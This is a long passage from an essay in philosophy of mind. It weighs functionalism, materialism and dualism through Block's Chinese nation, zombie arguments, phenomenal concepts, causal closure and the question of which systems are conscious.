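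The same reasoning applies when citizens replace neurons. As more of the pattern consists of radio messages, it becomes less clear that the person has any experience, and once the last neuron is gone, the nation definitely has none. A materialist who accepts both assumptions can say this without believing in anyone like Joe.

### What the arguments establish at most

Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that anything other than living cells could do everything that neurons do. If they are right, the laws of nature may rule out both Robot and Joe. Mogensen points out that this is consistent with organisational invariance, which does not imply that such duplicates could exist. Chalmers likewise notes that if silicon chips could not do what neurons do, silicon systems would be irrelevant to his principle. But the principle would then not apply to any nation that people could organise, because no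 such nation would duplicate a brain. Someone could therefore deny that a real nation feels anything without disputing Chalmers's argument.

If duplicates are possible and the argument succeeds, its conclusion holds only under our laws of nature. Chalmers gives two reasons why it cannot show that a functional duplicate without experience is metaphysically impossible. First, Joe is implausible, but the description of him does not seem to contain a contradiction. Second, and more importantly, the argument starts from the fact that you are conscious, which we know from experience. Even if two systems with your organisation could not differ in experience without contradiction, it would not follow that either had any, and in a world with different laws perhaps neither would.

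Functionalists and dualists such as Chalmers can therefore both accept the conclusion, though functionalists need another argument for identifying experience with functional organisation. Anyone who ties experience to neurons, whether materialist or dualist, has to reject the conclusion.

Block's original objection to functionalism still holds even if Chalmers is right about every case, because it only requires that a nation organised like a brain could lack experience in a world whose laws differ from ours. But Chalmers's argument makes it harder to deny that such a nation would have a headache in our world.

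## Does giving up functionalism mean giving up materialism?

Block's objection to functionalism looks like the dualist's argument against materialism, since the first requires only that a nation that feels nothing be possible, and the second requires only that a zombie be possible.

| | Against functionalism | Against materialism |
|---|---|---|
| What seems possible | A functional duplicate of you, such as the nation, that feels nothing | A physical duplicate of you, a zombie, that feels nothing |
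| The step | So such a duplicate is possible | So such a duplicate is possible |
| Conclusion | Experience is not a matter of functional organisation | The physical facts do not settle who has experience |

The parity charge is that anyone who accepts the Chinese nation argument but rejects the zombie argument has to explain why the middle step works in the first but not in the second.

Materialists can answer that the nation, unlike a zombie, differs physically from the person it duplicates, so experience could still depend on physical make-up even if the nation felt nothing. They can therefore consistently accept that an unfeeling nation is possible and deny that zombies are. But if the only support for Block's argument is that an unfeeling nation seems possible, materialists who accept it are inferring possibility from apparent possibility, an inference they reject when dualists use it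 to argue that zombies are possible.

### White's three positions

The philosopher Stephen White pressed a charge of this kind in *Curse of the Qualia* (1986). He sorted the alternatives to functionalism by their answers to three questions:

| Position | Could a functional duplicate have different qualia? | Could it have none? | Must someone like you in every objective respect have your qualia? |
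|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalist-functionalism, first version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physicalist-functionalism, second version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transcendentalism | Yes | Yes | No |

Block's 1978 view fits the first row. Shoemaker's fits the second, because he allowed for an inverted spectrum but thought absent qualia impossible. Chalmers's dualism fits the third.

White objects that the materialist positions in the first two rows face a problem about property dualism that functionalists had hoped to escape, and that these positions provide no principled way to determine which neural properties matter to how an experience feels. He concludes that transcendentalism is the only alternative to functionalism, and adds that critics of functionalism are unlikely to want it. So he was not arguing for dualism in 1986. According to Block's *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, White first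 used the argument about property dualism to support deflationism, the view that we can analyse experience a priori in terms such as function or thought, and later used it to support dualism.

### Max Black's objection

The problem about property dualism goes back to 1959, when Smart replied to an objection that he credited to the philosopher Max Black. Suppose scientists discover that a certain feeling of pain is an oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus. Since this is a discovery, we must have had two ways of picking out the same thing. Similarly, astronomers discovered that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. People had picked out Venus by two of its properties, its appearance in the evening and its appearance in the morning.

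Scientists pick out the oscillation by its effects on their instruments. It is natural to say that the rest of us pick out the feeling by how it feels. But then the brain state has a further property, its feel, and the materialist has to say whether that property is physical. If it isn't, property dualism is true. If it is, that would be a second discovery, and we would have to ask again by what property we pick out the feel.

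Smart answered that we pick out sensations in terms that leave open whether they are physical, and functionalists developed this into the claim that we pick out pain by its causes and effects. Someone who believes that the nation could have a state with all of pain's causes and effects, but no pain, cannot accept that claim. White thought that they could not appeal to a physical property either, because people could not know, just by understanding the words, that any physical description applies to whatever "that feeling" applies to.

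Block replies that we pick out the feeling by the feeling itself. When you think "this is the worst headache I have ever had", the headache serves as a sample in your thought, like a painted card that a decorator holds up while saying "this colour". The feeling and the property by which we pick it out are the same, so there is no second property to ask the question about. He answers White's point about descriptions with the phrase "that very wet thing". People who have never heard of hydrogen can use this phrase to pick something out by its wetness, and being wet is being covered or soaked with H₂O, which is a physical property.

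Block considers a reply White could make, that the property by which we pick something out cannot have a hidden nature, because only what a thinker grasps can explain how they could reasonably fail to recognise an identity. Block rightly objects that this leaves only functional and non-physical properties as candidates, and so assumes what White was trying to prove. The disagreement is about whether having a headache shows you everything about what a headache is. If it does, materialism is in trouble immediately, since nothing about the feeling suggests neurons. Otherwise, Black's objection gives materialists no reason to become functionalists or dualists.

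### Which neural properties matter?

White's other charge is harder to answer. Functionalists test whether a detail of the brain matters by asking whether changing it would change what causes the brain's states or what those states cause. Materialists who think the nation feels nothing have given up this test, because the nation's states have the same pattern of causes and effects as the brain's.

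Materialists who give up functionalism need another way to decide which physical properties matter to experience. Neurons have a particular chemistry, size and age, and they contain a particular mixture of carbon isotopes. Hardly anybody thinks the isotopes affect how a headache feels. But these materialists cannot dismiss the isotopes on the ground that swapping one for another would leave every neuron doing the same job, because the citizens in the Chinese nation do the same jobs as neurons too, and these materialists deny that the nation has experiences.

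White overstates the problem if he means that no principled answer is possible. Integrated information theory offers one, since isotopes make no difference to Φ, and neuroscientists may find others. The problem does not help dualists either, because a dualist who ties experience to neurons has to explain why the psychophysical laws depend on the chemistry and not the isotopes. It does give functionalists an advantage over both these dualists and non-functionalist materialists.

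### Pain and heat

Materialists often compare the identity of pain with a brain state to that of water with H₂O, which is necessary although it seems that it might have been false. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) did much to establish that such identities are necessary, but he denied that pain is similar. His main example is heat, which is molecular motion. "Heat" and "molecular motion" are rigid designators, meaning that each refers to the same thing whatever possible situation we are describing, so heat could not have been anything else. It seems otherwise because we recognise heat by a sensation, and there could have been creatures who got that sensation from something else, or who felt nothing when molecules moved quickly. Such creatures are possible, but we would be wrong to describe their world as one where heat is not molecular motion.

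This explanation works because heat is distinct from the sensation of heat. We don't recognise pain by a further sensation, so if someone's C-fibres fired without their feeling pain, they would not be in pain. Kripke imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, and making creatures who feel it as heat is a separate task. But after creating creatures whose C-fibres fire, God seems to have more to do, because the creatures might feel the firing as pain, as a tickle or not at all. If God really had that choice, pain and the firing of C-fibres are not identical.

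Kripke admitted that he had not ruled out every materialist reply to his argument. He also rejected the view that a brain state counts as pain because of its causes and effects, at least if the state has them only contingently. On that view, the pain you have now could have existed without being a pain, which he found absurd.

Kripke's argument also threatens functionalists who think that science could discover that pain is a functional state. God could apparently create the whole Chinese nation, with every radio working, and still have to decide whether it felt anything. So the argument gives no reason to prefer functionalism to the identity theory. The functionalists who escape it most easily are those who, like Dennett, deny that God would have anything left to decide.

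### Does the identity seem contingent, or just false?

Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, thinks that Kripke misdescribes how the identity strikes us. An identity seems contingent if it seems true but also seems as if it could have been false. Someone who thinks that Cicero and Tully were two men also believes that one could have existed without the other. They believe this because they think the identity is false, so we don't need to find a possible world that they are misdescribing. Papineau argues that zombies likewise seem possible because pain seems to be something other than brain activity in the actual world.

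As in his earlier book, Papineau attributes the impression that the identity is false to the fact that thinking about neurons does not recreate the feeling of pain. But a thought about measles is still about measles, even though it doesn't give you measles. He admits that he still has the impression. A dualist will say that the identity seems false because it is false. Papineau's explanation does not rule that out, but it gives materialists a reason not to trust the impression.

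Papineau's explanation also applies to the Chinese nation. Thinking about citizens with radios doesn't hurt either, so the nation will seem to lack pain whether or not it has any. A materialist who uses this explanation against the zombie argument therefore loses some of their evidence against functionalism.

### Concepts that contain experiences

Papineau and Block both appeal to phenomenal concepts, the concepts of experiences that we get by having those experiences. Jackson's scientist Mary gains one when she first sees red. The American philosopher Brian Loar made such concepts central to the defence of materialism in a 1990 paper. He compared them to the ability to recognise a kind of thing without knowing any theory about it. You might recognise a kind of cactus and only later learn that it is a species you have read about, so you had two concepts of one kind of plant. But you recognise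 the cactus by the experiences it causes in you, whereas Loar thought that we recognise an experience directly.

Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, which refer to a word by containing it. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) gives a similar account. Any neurons could carry your thought of water, as long as they are connected with water in the right way. But when you think of a pain you are having, the thought is about pain because the pain is part of it.

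This would explain why the gap appears even if materialism is true. A phenomenal concept does not describe an experience by its causes or its neurons, so we cannot deduce from facts about causes or neurons that the concept applies. As Carruthers and Veillet (2007) put it in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, however much physical or functional information we have, we can always think that it might all be true and this feeling still be absent. The gap would come from how we think about experience, and experience itself could still be physical.

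### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can reconcile materialism with the explanatory gap. For any special feature the materialist says our concepts have, he asks whether we can conceive of zombies that lack it.

- **If we can**, the physical facts do not explain why we have the feature, any more than they explain why we have experience. The materialist has explained one gap by opening another.
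- **If we cannot**, zombies have the feature too. But when Mary first sees red, she learns what it is like. Her zombie twin learns at most to sort red things from others and to think "I am in this state now". The feature therefore does not explain what Mary learns.

Chalmers notes that a functional duplicate made of silicon could replace the zombie in the dilemma. The Chinese nation could too, and it makes the dilemma more pressing for anyone who rejects functionalism, because they believe that such a system really would lack experience. Suppose the nation duplicates Mary, and its artificial eyes turn towards a ripe tomato for the first time. The citizens carry out every step that corresponds to her forming a new concept. If functional features explain what she learns, the nation has learned the same sort of thing.

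Papineau accepts that zombies would have a counterpart of our knowledge. Zombie Mary would gain a concept that contains one of her own states and refers to it, and her new belief about that state would be true. Zombie materialists could even correctly tell zombie dualists that they were confused. Chalmers replies that the zombies we conceive of are supposed to have much poorer inner lives than ours, not merely different ones. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether phenomenal consciousness exists, and finds it plausible that the one who denies it is right.

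Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara raises another objection to the second half of the dilemma. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a being needs all our mental attributes to be in our position, we can learn little about phenomenal concepts from the fact that zombies are not in it.

The best reply is Balog's. She grants that we can explain what Mary learns only by describing our phenomenal concepts in terms of feelings, and that the physical facts do not explain the concepts under that description. But the physical facts do explain them when we describe them in neural terms. If both descriptions are of the same fact, every gap is between ways of describing the world, and phenomenal concepts account for each one. Chalmers can object that a gap of this kind must be a gap in the world, but that is the dualist principle that phenomenal concepts were supposed to cast doubt on.

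Balog calls the result a stalemate, since each side can answer the other from its own assumptions. Chalmers nearly agrees. He thinks that accepting the second gap is a materialist's most reasonable response and that it does not immediately rule out materialism, but he objects that phenomenal concepts then give nobody a reason to be a materialist. Both points seem correct, because materialists can reject the step from conceivable zombies to possible ones but have not shown that the step is wrong.

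### The pull back towards functionalism

Some materialists also think this middle position is unstable. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls it property dualism in disguise and defends a materialism that denies the gap. James Tartaglia argues that phenomenal concepts conflict with materialism, so materialists should say these concepts misrepresent experience. He recommends giving them up and returning to the identity theory of Place and Smart. Byrne, in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent*, replies that the concepts are "metaphysically neutral", since thinking of a pain without thinking of neurons is not the same as thinking of it as something without neurons. If Byrne is right, materialists can keep phenomenal concepts without becoming illusionists.

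Materialists may find it harder to avoid functionalism. On Papineau's account, the nation that duplicates Mary also has a state it can think about by being in it. The nation is as convinced as she is that no description of radios captures this state, and it correctly believes that it is in the state. A materialist who says the nation feels nothing has to explain what it is missing.

One answer is that the nation has something like experience, which gives it just as much to know about, but that our word "experience" refers only to the neural kind. The dispute with functionalists then becomes largely verbal, and hardly anyone who finds the nation mindless means only that the word doesn't apply to it. Papineau, who thinks there may be no fact of the matter about whether silicon brains are conscious, might not object to this. The other answer is that the nation has nothing like experience. Then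 the functional features of phenomenal concepts do not explain why we have experience, and the materialist has to follow Balog and accept, without further explanation, that neural activity is a feeling and radio traffic is not.

That position is coherent. Functionalists also have to accept an unexplained identity, unless they are illusionists. But they don't have to say that, of two systems with the same convictions about their own experience, one has experience and the other has none.

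### Could feel nothing, or would feel nothing

Psychofunctionalists such as Fodor, who expect science to discover which functional state pain is, can use the same defence that materialists use against the zombie argument. They can say that we can conceive of the nation without pain, as we can conceive of water that isn't H₂O, but that neither is possible. They can use phenomenal concepts to explain why we can conceive of the nation without pain. So anyone who rejects functionalism only because an unfeeling nation is conceivable has no good reason to keep materialism, and the parity charge succeeds against them.

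It fails against someone who thinks that the nation would feel nothing if somebody organised it tomorrow. If they are right, the organised nation would be an actual functional duplicate without experience, and functionalism would be false without any step from what we can conceive to what is possible. Dualists have no matching claim about zombies, which Chalmers thinks our laws of nature probably rule out. Block's doubt in 1978 was mainly of this kind, about whether his nation would have any experiences.

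A materialist can therefore accept Block's argument and reject the dualist's, but only by relying on a judgement that Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons one by one makes hard to defend. If Godfrey-Smith is right that only living cells could do everything neurons do, no real nation could be a counterexample to functionalism, and the materialist would have to argue that neurons matter without appealing to the nation.

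## What giving up materialism costs

Materialists who reject functionalism have to say that neural activity is a feeling and radio traffic is not, and they cannot explain why. Someone who dislikes this might prefer the dualist view that a law of nature attaches feelings to neural activity. But materialists can easily explain how a feeling causes something, since they think it is a physical event. Dualists have much more trouble explaining this, and they also need more laws of nature.

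### Running a burnt hand under the tap

Suppose you touch a hot pan. Your hand hurts badly, and you hold it under the cold tap. It seems obvious that you do this because it hurts. Jerking your hand away is a poor example of what pain does, because your spinal cord triggers that reflex before you feel anything.

A physiologist could explain what you did without mentioning how it felt. The heat made nerve endings in your skin fire, and signals travelled up your arm and spinal cord to your brain. Activity spread through your brain until neurons in the motor cortex fired and your muscles contracted. Nobody knows every step, but each one seems to need only physical causes. Papineau turns this into an argument for materialism, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out roughly as follows:

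1. Experiences have physical effects, such as the movement of your hand to the tap.
2. Every physical event has a complete physical cause, which either makes it happen or fixes how likely it is.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not all have a second, separate cause.
4. So experiences are physical events.

Causal closure is the claim that physical events have complete physical causes. Nobody can prove it, and the main evidence for it comes from physiology. Nineteenth-century biologists could reasonably suspect that living things contained special vital or mental forces. Since then, physiologists have studied nerve cells in great detail and found only forces that also act outside living things.

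Without the third premise, a dualist could say that the neural activity and the pain were each enough to send your hand to the tap, as two marksmen might hit the same man in the heart at the same instant. Two sufficient causes could coincide occasionally, but it would be strange if they did so whenever anyone acted on a feeling. *Closing in on Causal Closure* quotes the philosopher Andrew Melnyk, who calls this an "intolerable coincidence".

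Jaegwon Kim made a similar point in his exclusion argument. If neural activity is enough to move your hand, a separate mental property does nothing to move it. Kim used this argument mostly against other materialists who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Functionalists who identify pain with a role, rather than with whatever plays the role, also need to answer it.

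List and Stoljar (2017), in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, reply that the argument depends on what "distinct" means. If it only means "not identical", they think dualists can deny that distinct properties exclude each other, and they find the argument unpersuasive on any other reading. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives an example of properties that are not identical but don't exclude each other. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. Being scarlet is not the same property as being red, but the card's being scarlet doesn't prevent its being red from causing the peck. The example helps materialists more than dualists, though, because nothing can be scarlet without being red, whereas a dualist thinks that your neural activity could have occurred without any pain.

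### Feelings that do nothing

Some dualists accept causal closure and say that your movement has two causes, the neural activity and the pain. Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, a materialist's defence of dualism, finds this view silly but says that the only objection to it is its complexity. The two causes don't occur together by coincidence if a psychophysical law produces the pain whenever the neural activity occurs. But the pain then makes no difference to the movement, because your hand would have gone to the tap in the same way if the law had not existed.

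The other option for a dualist who accepts closure is epiphenomenalism, the view that neural activity causes both your pain and your movement, but the pain causes nothing physical. T. H. Huxley, who defended this view in 1874, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine.

Most people find epiphenomenalism absurd. Chalmers replies that we would believe that pain moves our hands even if it did not. We feel the pain and see the hand move, but we do not notice the neural activity that causes both. Someone who knew nothing about air pressure might think that falling barometers cause storms. It is true, in a sense, that you would have left the tap alone if your hand had not hurt. Given the laws of our world, if there had been no pain, there would have been no neural activity of that kind to move your hand. Chalmers doubts that this makes the pain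 a cause, because the hair colours of identical twins are also reliably connected, and neither twin's hair colour causes the other's.

He does not call his view epiphenomenalism. He thinks causation is too poorly understood for anyone to be sure that experience has no effects, and he is drawn to the Russellian idea that experience is part of the inner nature of whatever does the causing. But he accepts that scientists could explain all our behaviour without mentioning experience.

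If feelings have no effects, natural selection can't have favoured them, so dualists who hold this view also have to explain why feelings exist. Frank Jackson answered that useless traits can come with useful ones. The weight of a polar bear's coat doesn't help the bear, but a warm coat has to be heavy. Feelings might come with useful brain activity in the same way.

William James raised a harder problem for epiphenomenalism in 1890. Burns hurt and eating when you are hungry is pleasant, as you would expect if feelings guided behaviour. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, animals that enjoyed being burnt but still avoided fire would have survived just as well. Epiphenomenalists have to say that the psychophysical laws happen to link unpleasant feelings to the states that make animals avoid things. Perhaps the laws are simple enough to make this unsurprising, but nobody has stated them.

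### Saying that it hurts

If pain causes nothing physical, it doesn't cause you to say "it hurts". Chalmers calls this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgement, and illustrates it with his zombie twin, who writes about the mysteries of consciousness, says how much he loves deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. The twin's world is purely physical, so the materialists there are right, and everything he writes must have a physical explanation. His brain is just like Chalmers's, so the same explanation accounts for what Chalmers wrote in *The Conscious Mind*.

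This is troubling because the things we know about usually help to explain why we believe in them. Astronomers believe in planets partly because planets exist. If we can fully explain why people believe in flying saucers without supposing that any exist, we have less reason to believe in them ourselves. Someone could argue in the same way that we should stop believing in consciousness once neuroscientists can explain why we talk about it. Chalmers calls this the most powerful argument for a reductive or eliminative view.

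He replies that people believe in flying saucers to explain something else, such as lights in the sky. Experience is itself one of the things we want to explain, not something we believe in to explain what people say. It would still need explaining even if neuroscientists could predict every word anyone said about it.

Chalmers thinks the usual accounts of knowledge do not explain how we know that we are conscious. You know there is a table in front of you because the table affects your eyes. But you could be hallucinating, and everything would seem the same. If a causal link were all that justified your belief that you are conscious, you could be wrong about that in the same way. But Chalmers says there is no situation in which everything seems the same to you and you have no experience, because your experience is at least part of how things seem.

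Chalmers concludes that the pain itself justifies your belief that you are in pain. Having an experience puts you in a direct relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. Acquaintance is more basic than belief, since we have many experiences that we never form beliefs about. It doesn't make every belief about experience correct, because a distracted person can still misjudge one. The zombie has no experience to be acquainted with, so his belief that he is in pain is unjustified, although he defends it in the same words. Chalmers accepts that you would have made the same judgement without the experience, but he thinks this is no reason to doubt that you have evidence now.

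This explains how you could have a good reason for your belief, but not how you could hold the belief for that reason. A juror who hears conclusive evidence of guilt but decides to convict by tossing a coin has a good reason to convict, but that reason plays no part in the verdict. If your pain has no influence on your judgement that you are in pain, you are like the juror. Chalmers's idea that an experience can be part of a belief about it helps only with the belief. You would have said and typed exactly the same words without the pain, and those words are true only because a psychophysical law happens to give you the experiences you describe.

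There are similar worries about memory and reference. If experiences have no effects, your experience of last night's sunset left no trace in your brain, yet you seem to remember how orange it looked. Chalmers replies that your acquaintance with the experience justified the judgement you made about the colour at the time, and that this judgement caused your present one. We can also refer to experiences that don't affect us, just as we can talk about the largest star in the universe even if it has never affected us. These replies are reasonable, though the first depends on your original judgement having been justified.

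### Laws that apply only to brains

Smart used the philosopher Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for sensations that were not brain processes, because producing them would take extra laws that nothing else in science depended on.

Dualists often reply that physicists have accepted new basic laws before, such as Maxwell's. Smart had anticipated this reply. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws about simple things such as particles, but he could not believe in a basic law that applied only to arrangements of billions of neurons.

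A basic law about neurons or the organisation of a whole brain would be complicated, which is a good objection to it. Dualists can instead propose deeper laws about something simpler, such as information or Φ, the measure of integrated information, but simple laws are likely to apply to simple systems too. On the version of integrated information theory used in Chalmers and McQueen's *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), two units that copy each other's states already have a little consciousness. So a dualist may have to choose between complicated basic laws and experience in very simple things. Many people would find the second option hard to believe, particularly if they became dualists because they were sure that a nation of a billion people felt nothing.

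Materialists also point to their record of explaining life, and much of thought, without anything non-physical. Chalmers thinks we should have expected this. We learn about life and the weather only through their effects on our senses, so if physics is causally closed, we could never have noticed anything about them that had no physical basis. Experience is the one thing we do not learn about this way, so success elsewhere is a poor guide to whether materialism can explain it.

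Lycan agrees that a simpler theory is more likely to be true, but only when nearly everything else is equal. Pain seems nothing like neural activity, and until materialists have explained why, simplicity cannot settle the matter. He also says that the correlations Smart wanted to explain have mostly failed to appear. People who believe that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square do not all share a type of neural state. He is right about beliefs like that one, but Smart was writing about sensations, and neural activity does vary in fairly regular ways with pain and with the colours people see.

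### Minds that move matter

Interactionists are dualists who deny causal closure. They say that your pain is nonphysical but helps cause your hand to move to the tap, so a purely physiological explanation of the movement is incomplete. They can easily explain why you said that it hurt, since on their view the pain helped cause you to say so.

The traditional objection is that a non-physical mind would have to add energy to the brain or take it away, and that energy is always conserved. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, reply that this misstates the physics. Consider a particle of mass *m* and speed *v*, whose potential energy *V* depends on its position *x* and perhaps also on the time *t*. Its total energy is

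E = ½mv² + V(x, t)

By Newton's second law, the particle's mass times its acceleration equals −∂V/∂x. If you use this to work out how fast the energy changes, everything cancels except one term:

dE/dt = ∂V/∂t

The energy stays constant if V depends only on position, but it changes if something outside the system changes V over time. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a much more general result, which connects the conservation of energy with the laws being the same at all times. Cucu and Pitts stress that each implies the other.

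If your mind acts on your brain at three o'clock on Tuesday and not before, what governs your brain changes over time, so by Noether's result the brain's energy is not conserved. The interactionist can accept this. An opponent who insists that energy must be conserved there is assuming that no mind acts on the brain. Cucu and Pitts add that Euler, the leading physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, was a firm interactionist and must have known the objection.

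They also think dualists should stop claiming that the mind merely moves existing energy around. A mind that did this would still act at some times and places and not others, so energy would not be conserved.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to refute interactionism by philosophical argument alone, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from physiology. When you push a child on a swing, the swing gains energy and you lose it. A mind that pushed neurons would have no energy to lose, and nobody has found anything else in nature that behaves like this. Cucu and Pitts agree that a decent objection to interactionism has to come from studying the brain. Measuring the brain's total energy would not help, since it uses about 20 joules a second and opening one channel in a neuron's membrane takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Neuroscientists would have to find neurons whose firing could not be explained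 by their inputs. Cucu suspects that there is a gap of this kind in the causes of voluntary action. Chalmers thinks that current physics offers little support for interactionism.

### Does consciousness collapse the wave function?

Quantum mechanics may already contain a gap. An unobserved particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several positions at once. Its wave function describes this combination and normally changes smoothly and predictably. But when someone measures the particle's position, they always find it in one place. On the standard picture, measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one of these positions, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The standard picture does not define measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse.

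Chalmers and McQueen try to turn the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function into a precise theory. They point out that physicists tend to reject the idea because it leads to dualism, while philosophers reject interactionist dualism because they think physics leaves no room for the mind to affect matter. Neither is a good reason to reject the two ideas together.

In the simplest version, conscious states can never be in a superposition, so any superposition that reaches a conscious brain collapses at once. This fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Over short periods, the chance that a system has moved to a new state grows with the square of the time. Suppose an unmeasured system has a 1 per cent chance of changing within a second. If you measure it a hundred times in that second, the chance of a change before each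 measurement is one in a million, so the chance over the whole second is about one in ten thousand. If consciousness could never enter a superposition, it would in effect be measured constantly, so no unconscious system could ever become conscious, and nobody could wake up from dreamless sleep.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of conscious states but suppose that these are unstable and soon collapse. They use integrated information theory to describe the conscious states, though another precise theory might work. The main drawback is that people would often be in a superposition of two experiences, and nobody knows what that would be like, or whether it would be like anything.

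On a dualist version of this theory, experience affects the physical world. If your brain is in a superposition of the states that go with seeing red and seeing blue, your consciousness may collapse to red, and you will then say that you see red. But the Born rule sets the probability of each outcome, and consciousness doesn't change it, so you are no more likely to say "I am conscious" than if some physical property had caused the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen admit that a "quantum zombie" could behave in the same way. They reply that an explanation without consciousness still leaves out the actual cause of what we do.

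Chalmers and McQueen also describe ways to test the theory. Physicists could use a quantum computer to put a simple system into a superposition of two states that the theory counts as different experiences. If the superposition lasted, it would rule out at least the version of the theory on which such states collapse quickly. The most direct test would be to isolate a person completely and look for signs of superposition, but this may never be feasible. They describe their results as mixed, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, on which collapse never happens.

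In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argued that no kind of interactionism solves the problem of self-report. If the mind contained "psychons", non-physical things that push neurons around, we could describe exactly how they push neurons and one another without mentioning that they have feelings. So we could imagine psychons that do all the same pushing and feel nothing. An interactionist can fairly reply that in our world the feelings do the pushing, but a materialist who identifies feelings with neural activity can say the same.

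### A materialist's defence of dualism

Lycan has been a materialist for forty years and says he can't take dualism seriously. He nevertheless concludes that the arguments alone don't support materialism much better than dualism. He defends Descartes's substance dualism because he thinks anyone who can defend that can also defend property dualism.

He considers nine objections and thinks the most damaging is the oldest, the problem of how something outside space could move something inside it. He agrees that nobody has a good model of this, but replies that there is no agreed theory of causation either. Dualists can also drop Descartes's claim that minds are outside space and put the mind where it feels as if it is, behind the eyes. Two physical things cannot be in the same place, but a non-physical thing could still be where your brain is. That location would also explain why your mind moves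 your body and not someone else's.

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that another objection came close to refuting this kind of dualism. If the mind only received sensations from the brain and sent it decisions, brain damage should leave reasoning and emotion largely intact, but it does not. Lycan replies that dualists don't have to limit the brain's role in this way. The mind might need the brain in order to reason, much as most people need a calculator for complicated sums.

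The reply makes dualism consistent with the evidence, but materialists already expected that evidence. Brain damage had to affect reasoning and emotion if the mind is the brain, but it might not have if the mind is a separate thing. So the evidence somewhat supports materialism, though it doesn't refute Descartes. It doesn't count against property dualists such as Chalmers, because the laws he proposes imply that experience will change when the brain's organisation does.

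Lycan asks of each objection to dualism whether it would convince a committed dualist. Few arguments in philosophy would pass that test. An undecided reader can reasonably weigh the objections together, and several moderate ones can add up to a strong case. Lycan thinks the charge that dualism is implausible may not be irrational, though it isn't an argument.

Bogardus goes further and doubts that any argument could rationally convert someone to whom dualism seems obvious. The argument's premises, taken together, would have to be more obvious than dualism. If you are 90 per cent sure of each of three independent premises, you should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three are true. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that pain is not neural activity should then conclude that at least one premise is false. The arithmetic is right, but the same standard would protect any strong conviction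 from argument, including the conviction that the nation feels nothing. Materialists such as Papineau dispute whether anyone is entitled to be that sure of dualism when they try to explain why it seems true.

### Which costs fall on everyone

A materialist who identifies pain with a neural state has a simple answer to Papineau's argument. The pain is one of the physical causes of your movement and of your saying that your hand hurts. Neither effect has a separate mental cause in addition to its physical ones, and no extra law connects the pain with the neural activity.

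Chalmers objects that materialists who find zombies conceivable are hardly better off than dualists, because we could explain everything you say in neural terms without implying that you feel anything. Even on their view, then, experience does not help to explain behaviour. The materialist can reply that if pain is the neural state, then an explanation in terms of that state is an explanation in terms of pain. Similarly, saying that a pipe burst because the H₂O in it froze explains the burst by the freezing of water, even to someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O.

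The problem comes back when we consider a different realiser. Suppose that surgeons replace your neurons with chips and that, as this materialist believes, you then feel nothing. You would still hold a burnt hand under the tap and say that it hurts. The pain you feel now does affect your behaviour, as Block pointed out in his reply to Shoemaker, but a state without feeling could have the same effects. Similarly, brass gives a doorstop the weight that holds the door open, but iron would do as well. Pain moves your hand because of its causes and effects, and on this view those are not what make it hurt.

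The same is true of what you say about your experience. After the operation, you would write the same sentences about how much your hand hurt, and they would be false. The materialist can explain why your reports are true now, but an epiphenomenalist can't. James's problem also returns, because if feeling depends on the material, natural selection could favour states that make animals avoid burns, but it could not favour a state that hurts over one that has the same effects without hurting.

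Anyone who thinks that experience could change while functional organisation stayed the same faces these problems. Only dualists also need extra basic laws and must choose between feelings that have no effects, effects that have two causes, and gaps in physics.

| View | Is pain a physical cause of what you do? | Does the view need extra basic laws? | Could a functional duplicate of you sincerely say "it hurts" and feel nothing? |
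|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes, if a role can be a cause as well as its realiser | No | No |
| Realiser-based materialism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chalmers's dualism | No | Yes | Not under our laws |
| Realiser-based dualism | No | Yes | Yes |

Dualists who think that organisation fixes experience avoid the problem of people with chips in their heads who are wrong about their own pain, since on their view no such people could exist in our world. Realiser-based dualists have every problem in the table. Someone who becomes a dualist but still denies that the nation feels anything therefore takes on the difficulties about causes and laws and keeps the problem of duplicates who mistakenly say they are in pain.

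## How could anyone tell which systems are conscious?

Anyone who thinks that a functional duplicate of you could feel nothing needs a way to tell such a duplicate from a being that is in pain. Functionalists have a test, at least in principle. If scientists found the right pattern of causes and effects in the nation, that would be enough to show that it was in pain. But functionalists disagree about which pattern matters, and nobody can yet trace the full pattern in a human brain.

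Opponents of functionalism cannot settle the matter by checking a system's functional organisation, and asking the nation would not help, since it would give the same answers whether or not it felt anything. Materialists who tie pain to a neural state can look for that state in other creatures. This is a sensible way to decide about a patient who cannot speak, and perhaps about a rabbit. It helps much less with a being that has no neurons, because something else might realise pain in that being.

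### Commander Data

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, argues that materialists who take experience seriously have trouble explaining how anyone could tell which systems are conscious. The "hard problem" is to explain why a certain brain state goes with a certain experience, or with any experience at all. Block's "harder problem" is how we could ever know whether a being physically unlike us has experiences.

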